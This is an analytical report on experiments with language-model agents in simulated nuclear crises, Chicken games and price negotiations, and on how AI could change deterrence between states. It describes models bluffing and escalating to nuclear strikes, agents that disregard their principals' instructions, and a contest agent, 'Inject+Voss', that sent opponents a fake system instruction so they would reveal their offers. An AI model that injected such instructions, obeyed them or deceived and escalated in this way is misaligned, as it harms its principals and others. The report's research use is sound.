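| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action matched signal** | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| **Action stronger than signal** | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| **Action weaker than signal** | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| **Signals rated highly credible** | 51% | 52% | 21% |
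| **Resolve rated highly credible** | 46% | 51% | 26% |

In the ratings, resolve means following through on stated objectives and threats, which is closer to what this report calls displayed resolve. Gemini often described its unpredictability as a tool, as in the madman theory. It had the lowest ratings and won the fewest games.

Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had signaled about equally often. When they didn't, Claude tended to do more than it had announced and GPT-5.2 tended to do less. Payne describes Claude's pattern as a two-stage strategy. Below a score of 200, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, which built trust. Between 200 and 500, 70 percent of its actions went beyond what it had signaled.

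The measure may explain part of this contrast. An action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. Conventional rungs are only about 10 points apart, so a model that announced sanctions and then started artillery exchanges could still count as consistent. Most of the nuclear rungs are at least 75 points apart, so even a one-rung difference usually counts as a mismatch.

GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged opponents to pressure it in the open-ended games. It issued 241 conditional threats across the tournament, seven times as many as Claude, and often failed to carry them out. In one game, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had bluffed twice about nuclear weapons and called it a systematic bluffer. In another, GPT-5.2 correctly observed that its opponent saw restraint as weakness, but it continued to hold back.

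Payne argues that GPT-5.2 had the wrong kind of credibility because its opponents trusted it not to retaliate. He cites its resolve rating of 51 percent, the highest of the three models. But that figure combines its rating in the open-ended games, which was 43 percent, slightly below Claude's 46, with its rating in the deadline games, which was 67 percent and where GPT-5.2 did follow through. The ratings fit the simpler explanation that opponents saw GPT-5.2 back down and expected it to do so again.

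The same expectation left opponents unprepared when GPT-5.2 changed its behavior. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points and was close to outright victory. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude thought might be a sign of weakening resolve, and Claude forecast no more than a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and immediately won the game, a swing of nearly nine points.

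Gemini made a similar mistake in the regime survival scenario. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signaled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons for fear of Gemini's "95% nuclear superiority", according to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, Payne's own account of the study. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack.

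Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built up its reputation for restraint on purpose. On turn 19, it signaled the same nuclear campaign that it then chose, which would be odd if it meant to deceive, although Gemini could not have read the signal in time. The advantage of surprise would be hard to repeat outside the simulation, because an agent would no longer seem restrained to opponents that had faced it before or watched its earlier games.

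### No model made a concession

Eight of the 30 rungs are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (6.9 percent of all actions).

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's rules could also explain the behavior, since a concession loses territory, territory decides the game, and ending the crisis peacefully earns no points. Several prompts also warn that a leader who seems weak will lose allies or invite further challenges.

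The rules explain the absence of large withdrawals better than the absence of small ones. A symbolic gesture scores −5 and returning to the starting line scores 0, so the gesture would have lost almost no extra territory. But the models couldn't see the scores, and the warnings about weakness may have put them off even the mildest option. Running the game without the warnings would show how much they mattered.

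Threats also rarely made opponents de-escalate. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. That figure covers signals and threats as well as nuclear use, although Axios reported it as the response to nuclear use. For nuclear use alone, Payne gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another. These rates are hard to judge without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

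### Strength against willingness to escalate

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) concludes that willingness to escalate "often mattered more than raw capability". Payne's main evidence is what he calls the superiority paradox. He writes that GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear forces in the open-ended games but lost every time.

GPT-5.2's four losses in open-ended games aren't clear cases of a stronger side losing. Payne's footnotes quote Claude, in one of these games, as both the declining leader of the established order and the aggressor. Only Alpha, the state with the larger nuclear arsenal, could be both in that scenario, so Claude must have played Alpha. GPT-5.2 can therefore have had nuclear superiority in at most three of the losses, and even then its state had much weaker conventional forces.

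The study's closest thing to a direct test of material advantage is the win rate by role, reported in an appendix. Alpha won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If each game were a coin toss, Alpha would do at least that well 41 percent of the time. But Alpha had more warheads and fewer troops, so an advantage from its arsenal could have canceled out a disadvantage from its army. Alpha was also always the aggressor, had the more cautious leader, and had 34 of the tournament's 46 accidents. To measure the effect of either the arsenal or the army, a researcher would have to change the forces and keep everything else the same.

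Payne's comparison of GPT-5.2 with itself is better evidence. With the same two sets of forces available, the model lost when it held back and won most of its games when it escalated. But the rules nearly guarantee that escalation helps, because the side on the higher rung gains territory whether or not its opponent is deterred. Nobody surrendered in Payne's games, and the winners took territory by escalating further than their opponents, whereas the more resolute side in Powell's brinkmanship game wins because the other side quits.

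The rules also penalize disaster only lightly. They treat mutual destruction as a separate outcome only if both sides choose strategic nuclear war on the same turn, which never happened. A side that launches an all-out attack alone can win the game. If a model cares only about winning, nuclear war is no worse for it than any other defeat. In the formula for the risk limit, the payoff for disaster then equals the payoff for giving way, so the limit is 1. Such a player should accept any risk rather than lose, and doing so would not be reckless by the game's standards.

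The models' restraint arguably needs more explaining than their escalation. Claude repeatedly threatened cities but never went further. GPT-5.2 chose escalation levels of 725 and 950 in its two most extreme games, and accidents raised both to 1,000, the level for strategic nuclear war. Payne describes these attacks as choices in several footnotes, but says in his main text that only Gemini ever chose strategic nuclear war. He suspects that training with human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline can overcome, and also affected which targets it was willing to hit, but he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

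### Critics and follow-up experiments

The most widely reported result was that 95 percent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its moves. Both figures can be true because a game had about 31 moves on average, and a single strike was enough for it to count as involving nuclear use. If each move had an independent one in ten chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 percent of 31-move games would contain at least one.

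The same critique objects that accidents could only escalate, and that each model's totals include them. Accidents produced two of the three all-out attacks. They may also have produced some of the tactical strikes, because a nuclear threat is only one rung below limited nuclear use. The critique is right that Payne should have reported intended and accidental actions separately. But accidents can't explain why the models so often chose rungs near the top of the ladder.

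In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, let AI players write their own moves and set their own goals in a border crisis between two nuclear states, Red and Blue. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided both. The players used nuclear weapons against each other only when Red received the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

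Red became more aggressive when instructed to win, but not when given extra weapons. The instruction in effect raised Red's stakes, because compromise now counted as failure. But League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version. Their game also differed from Payne's by having free-form moves and self-chosen goals, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the two factors separately.

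Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace the escalation to the models' training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy analyze threats and commitments at length, but there is much less writing on how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials voice doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn an exaggerated picture of resolve. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models teach us about models but very little about how human leaders would behave.

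Payne's results suggest that neither the rules nor the training texts fully explain the models' behavior. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in an open-ended alliance crisis, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Claude's game against itself, also open-ended, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. The rules were the same, and both models were presumably trained on much of the same strategic literature. The difference must come largely from the models' dispositions or the scenario, and GPT-5.2 was also restrained in the scenario Claude had played. A goal that rewards winning seems to make escalation attractive, and the model's disposition then affects how far it escalates.

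More detailed scenarios also give less dramatic results. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, describes hundreds of simulated runs of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to start using nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional conventional war, well before their survival was in doubt. Nuclear use usually remained limited, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, every game had a winner. Keay's setup required the model to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, so his results, like Payne's, depend on the instructions.

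### Chicken between language models

Games of Chicken are a useful check because the prompt specifies a penalty for disaster. Agents mostly cooperated in the safety-related Chicken scenarios described earlier.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* had ten open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them, play single rounds of Chicken against each other. Each pairing played 300 times. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 100 for the best:

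| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Granite 4.1 3B** | 3 | 87.5 |
| **Granite 4.1 30B** | 30 | 87.3 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 70 | 69.9 |
| **Granite 4.1 8B** | 8 | 69.6 |

The two highest-scoring models never dared, while the lowest-scoring one dared in 96 percent of rounds. The smallest Granite model had the best score of all ten, and the largest model in the study was almost last. Across all five games, size was only weakly related to payoff.

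A model that dares gets 100 if its opponent yields and 0 if they crash. Granite 8B almost always dared and scored about 70, so its opponents must have yielded about seven times in ten. They would have needed to yield almost nine times in ten for it to do better than a model that always yields.

The models played single rounds with no memory of earlier ones, so a bold model could not build a reputation that would make later opponents yield, which is the main benefit boldness might bring. If an opponent knew that Granite 8B nearly always dares, its best reply would be to yield, and the ranking could reverse. The experiment therefore shows that daring is a disadvantage against strangers, but it provides little evidence about agents whose habits are public.

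Higher stakes should make insisting rarer still. In the contest for the computing slot, with a prize of 10 and a loss of 30, insisting is worthwhile only if the opponent insists less than a third of the time (V/C, the prize divided by the loss). If the loss rises to 90, the cutoff falls to a ninth. A *loss-averse* agent, one that gives losses more weight than equal gains, behaves as if the stakes were higher than they are. If it counts losses double, its cutoff in the original contest is a sixth. It will clash less often, but an opponent that knows this can make it give up contests that its principal's payoffs would justify continuing.

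The available measurements suggest that most models are cautious in such games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* scored 25 models on an index of risk-taking, where 1 means always taking the risk, and 20 of them scored below 0.09. The index combines ordinary Chicken, a version with a worse crash, and two games about communication, so it can't show how much the worse crash itself changed behavior.

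Different payoffs may help explain why models were cautious in Chicken but escalated in Payne's crises. A crash in Chicken is worse than yielding, and the players know it. In Payne's game, the worst result for a player was to lose, and a nuclear strike could prevent that. The comparison is loose, because only one of Payne's three models, Gemini 3 Flash, was also among the 25 tested in Chicken.

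## Capability, patience and toughness in bargaining between AI agents

When two agents haggle over a price, the worst outcome is usually that no sale happens. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate prices with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Researchers have run many thousands of price negotiations between agents and can usually measure in money which side did better.

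Most of these experiments compare models by general ability, which may or may not make an agent a more skillful bargainer.

### Better models often get better prices

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy and how to bargain for them. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting them.

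Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a seller gap this large about 3 percent of the time and a buyer gap this large about 1.5 percent of the time. One seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

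Opus sellers also averaged $24.18 from buyers with Haiku and $18.63 from buyers with Opus. That $5.55 gap probably exaggerates the harm of having a weaker agent, because the two groups bought different items. The $2.45 estimate above holds the item constant, but even it may be too high, since the agents chose their own trades and, as Anthropic notes, Opus may have found better opportunities.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

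Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for one that negotiated hard. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that gain came from setting asking prices about $26 higher. Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions, and an experiment with 69 people could easily miss a modest effect. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that tough instructions don't help than that better models do.

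Weaker agents also got worse prices in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which agents negotiated over real consumer products. Buyers with a weaker agent paid around 2 percent more than buyers whose agent was as strong as the seller's, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. Some agents also ignored their instructions. One buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900.

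*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reports the widest comparison, with more than 5,000 games played by over 30 models. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers measured general ability by LMArena ratings, which are based on people's votes on which of two models answered better. Stronger agents increased the total gain and also took more from weaker opponents.

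A stronger agent can increase the total gain and still leave the weaker agent worse off by taking a larger share. Suppose two equal agents would split a gain of 100 evenly. If a stronger agent replaced one of them, found a trade that raised the total to 110, and kept 62, the other would get 48 instead of 50.

The senior thesis of the same title (2026), an earlier account of the work, measures exploitation against a fair benchmark. For items and treaties, the benchmark is Nash's bargaining solution. For shared projects, it is a rule that charges each party according to how much it values them. The thesis found the clearest signs of exploitation in dividing items and negotiating treaties. In the later paper, however, treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when agents differed in ability. The weaker side's loss evidently depends on the game, but it isn't settled which games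 are safest for that side.

### Where general ability stops helping

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) concluded instead that models do not negotiate better as they improve. Their agents bargained over a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, but two of the four models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain.

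The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion. All four were small OpenAI models, and each negotiated only with a copy of itself. If a new version were better at both buying and selling, the two improvements could cancel out and leave the price unchanged.

Shah and colleagues' findings on leverage are more useful. They gave one or both sides a strong or weak alternative to the deal, along with low or high time pressure, and these changes had little effect on how the models bargained. When the prompts included details of the house, GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six combinations, and GPT-4.1-nano at or near $235,000 in all six. A principal in a strong position gains nothing from it if the agent bargains as though the position were weak.

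Agents can also fail to benefit from information about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of a large open model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. In some runs the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. The seller's written reasoning showed that it understood the list, yet the seller did worse and the buyer did better than in runs without it. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. The final terms depended more on the first price either side named than on what the two sides valued.

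Opening prices mattered just as much in *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025). When models bargained with copies of themselves, the correlation between the first offer and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In games between different models, Gemini did well as both buyer and seller, while Claude did well as a seller but badly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on general benchmarks but quite different bargaining results.

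General ability therefore seems to help on average over a wide range of models, but it is a poor guide to how two models of similar ability will fare against each other. Zhang and colleagues also found that giving a model more computation to reason with did not reliably improve its results.

### What it is worth to be able to wait

Rubinstein's model of alternating offers puts an exact value on patience. Suppose the retailer and the laboratory from the earlier example have to divide the saving from a joint booking, and the retailer makes the first offer. The retailer's discount factor is δ1 and the laboratory's is δ2.

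Let x be the share the retailer keeps when it is the one proposing, and y the share the laboratory keeps when it proposes. The laboratory could refuse an offer, wait one round and propose y for itself, which is worth δ2y to it now. The retailer has to offer at least that much and has no reason to offer more, so x = 1 − δ2y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ1x. Putting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

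x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the retailer gets 0.53 of the saving. If the laboratory's factor falls to 0.8, the retailer gets 0.71. It would still get 0.64 if the laboratory made the first offer, so patience matters much more here than going first.

The retailer never actually has to wait for its larger share, because both sides know that it could do so more cheaply.

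In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested whether language models bargain in this way. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but in most experiments both agents' prompts stated how patient each side was.

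General ability governed how much value the agents created. These are the results when each model bargained with a copy of itself:

| | Flagship models | Mid-tier models | Baseline models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the possible surplus created** | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% |
| **Negotiations ending in a loss for one side** | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% |
| **Average number of rounds** | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 |
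| **Share of the surplus left after the cost of delay** | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% |

The loss-making deals came mostly from the two oldest models, neither of which was a reasoning model, even though the prompts told every agent to reject such deals. The flagship models avoided them and negotiated better terms, but took longer. Once Liang and Xu discounted the deals for delay, using the discount factors in the prompts, the flagship models had no advantage over the baseline ones. How much better the flagship models are therefore depends on how much value a deal loses with each round of talks. A round between machines takes seconds, so the actual loss may be close to zero.

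Announced patience had the largest effect on who got the surplus, although the models responded to it less than theory predicts. The theory column comes from a version of the model that allows for the buyer's private information:

| Discount factors | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9** | 13% | 40% |
| **Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4** | 91% | 71% |

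The experiment varied patience, the model's tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer. Together these factors explained only 15 percent of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, or about 14 percent of the total.

The company that made the model, which was not among those four factors, had a large effect. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40 percent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. That 30-point range is about as wide as the gap between the two extremes of patience.

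A model that gives buyers a large share isn't necessarily a good buyer. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, gave the buyer 91 percent when it bargained with itself. When Liang and Xu paired the three companies' flagships with each other, it became clear that Qwen's seller had been conceding too much:

| Share of the surplus kept | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-3-Pro** | 67% | 48% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 55% | 43% |
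| **Qwen3-Max** | 60% | 27% |

(Qwen's share as buyer is calculated from what its opponents kept.) The buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points when models from different companies switched roles, and by about 17 points when a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model did. Liang and Xu conclude that the bargaining habits of a provider's models can override general ability. The evidence for this is a little thin, because their contests between companies involved only flagships. Testing a weak model from one company against a strong model from another would show how large a gap in ability such habits can overcome.

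The two OpenAI models also show one way a more capable agent can get a larger share. When each sold to the other, GPT-5.2 took 0.43 more rounds to settle than the smaller GPT-5-mini and earned $931 on average, compared with $680. Both bargained under the same set of discount factors, so the stronger model made better use of the same ability to wait.

### Whose patience is in the prompt

In Rubinstein's model, a party's discount factor represents both how much it loses from delay and how it bargains. Liang and Xu point out that these can differ when an AI agent bargains for a principal. The principal's actual loss from delay depends on things like deliveries, approvals and cash, and is hard to change, but the principal can write any discount factor into its agent's prompt.

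What should it write? Liang and Xu held the opponent's discount factor at 0.9 and gave the principal's agent a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4. They then valued each result at the principal's real patience. The best setting, averaged over conditions, varied from model to model:

| Principal's real patience | Selling agents (nine models) | Buying agents (nine models) |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | The true figure is best for all nine | The true figure is best for four, a lower one for five |
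| **0.7** | A higher figure is best for seven, the true one for two | The true figure is best for four, a higher one for three, a lower one for two |

A seller who lost a moderate amount from delay usually did better with an agent that acted more patient than the seller was. The formula predicts this, since a more patient bargainer gets a larger share. The results for buyers are harder to explain. Five models earned more for a patient buyer when the prompt made them less patient than the buyer was. One possible reason is that an agent that treats delay as a small loss drags out the talks, and the principal loses value in the extra rounds.

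The gains from choosing the best setting are probably smaller than Liang and Xu's figures suggest, because they picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. They also didn't let both principals choose at once. If both could, they might compete to set ever tougher prompts.

The bigger limitation is that the opponent always knew the discount factor in the prompt, so a principal that wrote 0.9 did not have to convince anyone. Outside the experiment, an opponent would hear only a claim of patience and would have the same reason to doubt it as the retailer's agent had to doubt the laboratory's message about a deadline. When Liang and Xu removed discount factors from the prompts in another set of runs, the talks took longer, but the differences between providers remained.

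### Warmth, dominance and the habit of refusing

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of how an agent's manner affects its results. In a competition, people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations with each other over prices, apartment rentals and job contracts. Another model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and separately for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests), so an agent could be high in both.

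Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned less per deal than other agents. Dominant agents claimed more in each deal but more often failed to reach one. In pure price negotiations, dominant agents still came out ahead, even counting the failed negotiations.

Ruthlessness can backfire in bargaining between AI agents. One participant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that only winning mattered. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it had trouble claiming value. A more successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above everything else and then to get "every drop of value" out of the deal.

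An agent's average earnings are the probability that it reaches a deal multiplied by its average payoff when it does. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. In an example with invented numbers, a warm agent that reaches a deal in 95 percent of negotiations and keeps 45 percent of the surplus in each deal earns an average of 43 percent of the surplus. A ruthless agent that reaches a deal 60 percent of the time and keeps 60 percent averages 36 percent. A friendly but firm agent that reaches a deal 85 percent of the time and keeps 55 percent averages 47 percent.

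The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used a trick that had nothing to do with patience or resolve. It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, and promised that it would not see the answer. Some complied, but the trick left opponents with a very poor opinion of the agent.

Because people wrote their own prompts, warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. The competition also provides little evidence about bargaining between very unequal sides. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when its opponent treats it coldly, so warmth may matter less when power is very unequal.

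*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme form of inequality, in which one agent holds the money and the other can only ask for it. The holder had $100 and was told to keep as much as it could. The requester tried to raise money for a cause through appeals and arguments, without threats or deception. Fifteen agents played each other in both roles, in 1,049 games.

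Which agent held the money explained 47 percent of the variation in how much changed hands, and which agent asked for it explained 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. Holders that refused the first request tended to lose least. Holders eventually gave away everything in 4 percent of games where their first gift was $5 or less, and in 80 percent of games where it was between $25 and $50.

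Training could create or destroy this habit of refusing. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never refused anything. As a holder, the model gave away 12 percent of its money before the training and 84 percent afterward. They trained another model on games in which two very firm holders gave away nothing, and its losses fell from 95 percent to 1 percent.

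Holders in this game lost nothing by being firm. A holder that refused every request kept its $100, whereas a seller that refuses every offer makes no sale. Every holder was also instructed to keep the money, so some of the difference between holders may come from how faithfully they followed that instruction. The results suggest that an agent guarding a budget should be ready to refuse requests, much as states found it easier to keep what they had than to take something new. We can't infer from them how tough an agent should be when it needs the other side's agreement.

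### Sounding tough and being able to wait

The experiments' results on toughness seem to conflict. Aggressive instructions made no clear difference in Project Deal, dominance helped in the competition's price talks, patience mattered a great deal in Liang and Xu's experiment, and the outcome depended almost entirely on refusal in the game of requesters and holders. The differences are partly due to sample size, since the competition's 180,098 negotiations were enough to detect effects that would not show up in Project Deal's 782 transactions.

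But these experiments also differed in what they changed about the agents. An instruction to "negotiate hard" may change an agent's tone and perhaps its first offer, but it doesn't change the agent's payoffs or specify which offers to refuse or how long to hold out. A discount factor changes the payoffs, so the agent can work out how much it would lose by going another round. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the opponent could work this out too.

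Where toughness did help, it affected terms or timing. Project Deal's aggressive sellers got more because they asked for more. GPT-5.2 earned more as a seller by holding out longer. The differences between providers persisted when Liang and Xu let the agents exchange only numbers, so the agents' wording can't fully explain them.

To hold out, an agent must also be able to survive a refusal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier language models and some purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents gained the most, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. Aggressive offers make sense for an agent that loses little when it is rejected, but they are a poor policy if opponents walk away for good, as they did from "The Art of the Deal".

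A principal's strength in ordinary bargaining therefore comes from having a good alternative, losing little by waiting, and having an agent that can use these advantages. The small models in Shah and colleagues' experiment had such advantages but ignored them. A principal that lacks them can tell its agent to pretend otherwise, but the pretense may be hard to keep up between machines, because an agent's refusal of ten offers in a minute is little evidence that its principal could wait a month.

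### Why a shared disaster could reverse the results

All these experiments treat a failed negotiation as worth zero, or as leaving both sides with what they had, so an agent that bargains hard risks only what it would have gained from a deal. Suppose an agent can have 50 of a surplus of 100 now, or demand 70 and run a 20 percent risk that the talks collapse. The demand is worth 0.8 × 70 = 56 on average, so it is the better choice. If the agent's principal would also lose 100 in a collapse, the same demand is worth 56 − 0.2 × 100 = 36, and the agent should take the 50. Taking the 50 is better whenever that loss is above 30.

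Driving an opponent away also has opposite effects in the two settings, since it loses the deal in a sale but wins the prize in brinkmanship. Agents walked away from "The Art of the Deal" because they had little to lose by leaving. The same manner might have done well in a game of Chicken against cautious opponents, but it would have been disastrous against an equally ruthless one. Warmth may be less valuable in Chicken because neither side needs the other to stay.

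The effect of patience in ordinary bargaining does not carry over directly to crises either. The formula for the risk limit has no discount factor. An agent that holds out for another round of ordinary bargaining loses a little value, but in a crisis that grows more dangerous with time, it also raises the chance of disaster. A principal that could bear months of delay might not be able to bear that added risk. An agent that is more patient than its principal can earn the principal more money, as Liang and Xu's sellers did, but a reckless agent usually leaves its principal worse off.

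General ability might matter more when a shared disaster is possible, because mistakes do more harm. The baseline models that accepted loss-making contracts failed to apply a simple rule about their own payoffs, and the same failure could be ruinous there. But ability also helped the stronger models hold out for better terms, which is dangerous when holding out can lead to disaster.

A small change to Liang and Xu's game would test these points. After each round without an agreement, the experimenter could add a small chance that the talks end and both sides lose more than the whole deal is worth. Varying that chance and the discount factors separately would show whether the models that gain most by waiting also stop holding out when the risk is too high.

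## AI in contests between unequal states

AI could affect a crisis between nuclear states even if no government let a language model make its decisions. A state's risk limit, R = (w − s)/(w − d), depends on how it values winning (w), giving way (s) and disaster (d), and AI could change all three values. AI could also change what each state believes about the other's limit.

### How AI could change a state's risk limit

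Suppose two states dispute a territory with factories that make advanced AI chips. As in the earlier table of risk limits, they have the same stakes, but disaster is worth −40 to the strong side and −90 to the weak one, so their limits are 0.4 and 0.2. If the factories come to decide who leads in AI, winning might be worth 30 to each side instead of 10, and giving way −30 instead of −10. The limits then rise to 0.86 and 0.5. The strong side can still outlast the weak one, but both may run much more risk before one quits. If only the weak side thinks that leadership in AI is at stake, it can win because its limit of 0.5 exceeds the strong side's 0.4, as in the table's case where the weak side has triple stakes.

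AI could also reduce the damage a state expects from a war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, mention research on whether AI could help a state find an opponent's nuclear submarines and other launchers, which it might then destroy before they fire. In the earlier example of missile defense, a state that stood to lose 2,000 had a risk limit of about 1 percent. Either destroying 90 percent of the opponent's weapons before launch or intercepting 90 percent of those launched would raise the limit to nearly 10 percent. With both, only one weapon in 100 would get through, and the limit would rise to 67 percent. Two systems that each have a small effect alone could therefore make a state much bolder together. The calculation assumes that damage is proportional to the number of weapons that arrive. If the first few do most of the harm, as Glaser argued, the limit stays low.

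Hacking an opponent's nuclear command system might have a similar effect. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games with officers, officials and academics in which some groups could do this. In one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of those groups chose to launch a nuclear attack.

Better early warning could help the weaker side instead. A state that reliably detects an attack is harder to disarm, so its opponent must still expect retaliation. More accurate warning would also reduce false alarms.

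A computer can mislead a government about its opponent. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it mostly data that confirmed their view that the United States was aggressive. Its biased output contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise.

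### Threats that a machine would carry out

A leader whose threat seems too damaging to carry out could hand the decision to a machine whose choice doesn't depend on the damage. This is an extreme form of tying hands. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain to test whether handing over the decision makes a threat more credible.

Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning, and said whether Britain should help it do so. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat and answered again. In some versions, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

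In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, 35 percent thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56 percent thought so after an explicit threat. Automation raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. It also increased the share, from 11 to 20 percent, who strongly opposed crossing the line.

This version told respondents outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped that sentence. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

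The third experiment used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, who each read both kinds of explicit threat:

| | Vague warning | Explicit, not automated | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line** | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| **Effectiveness of the threat (7-point scale)** | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| **Estimated chance of accidental use** | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

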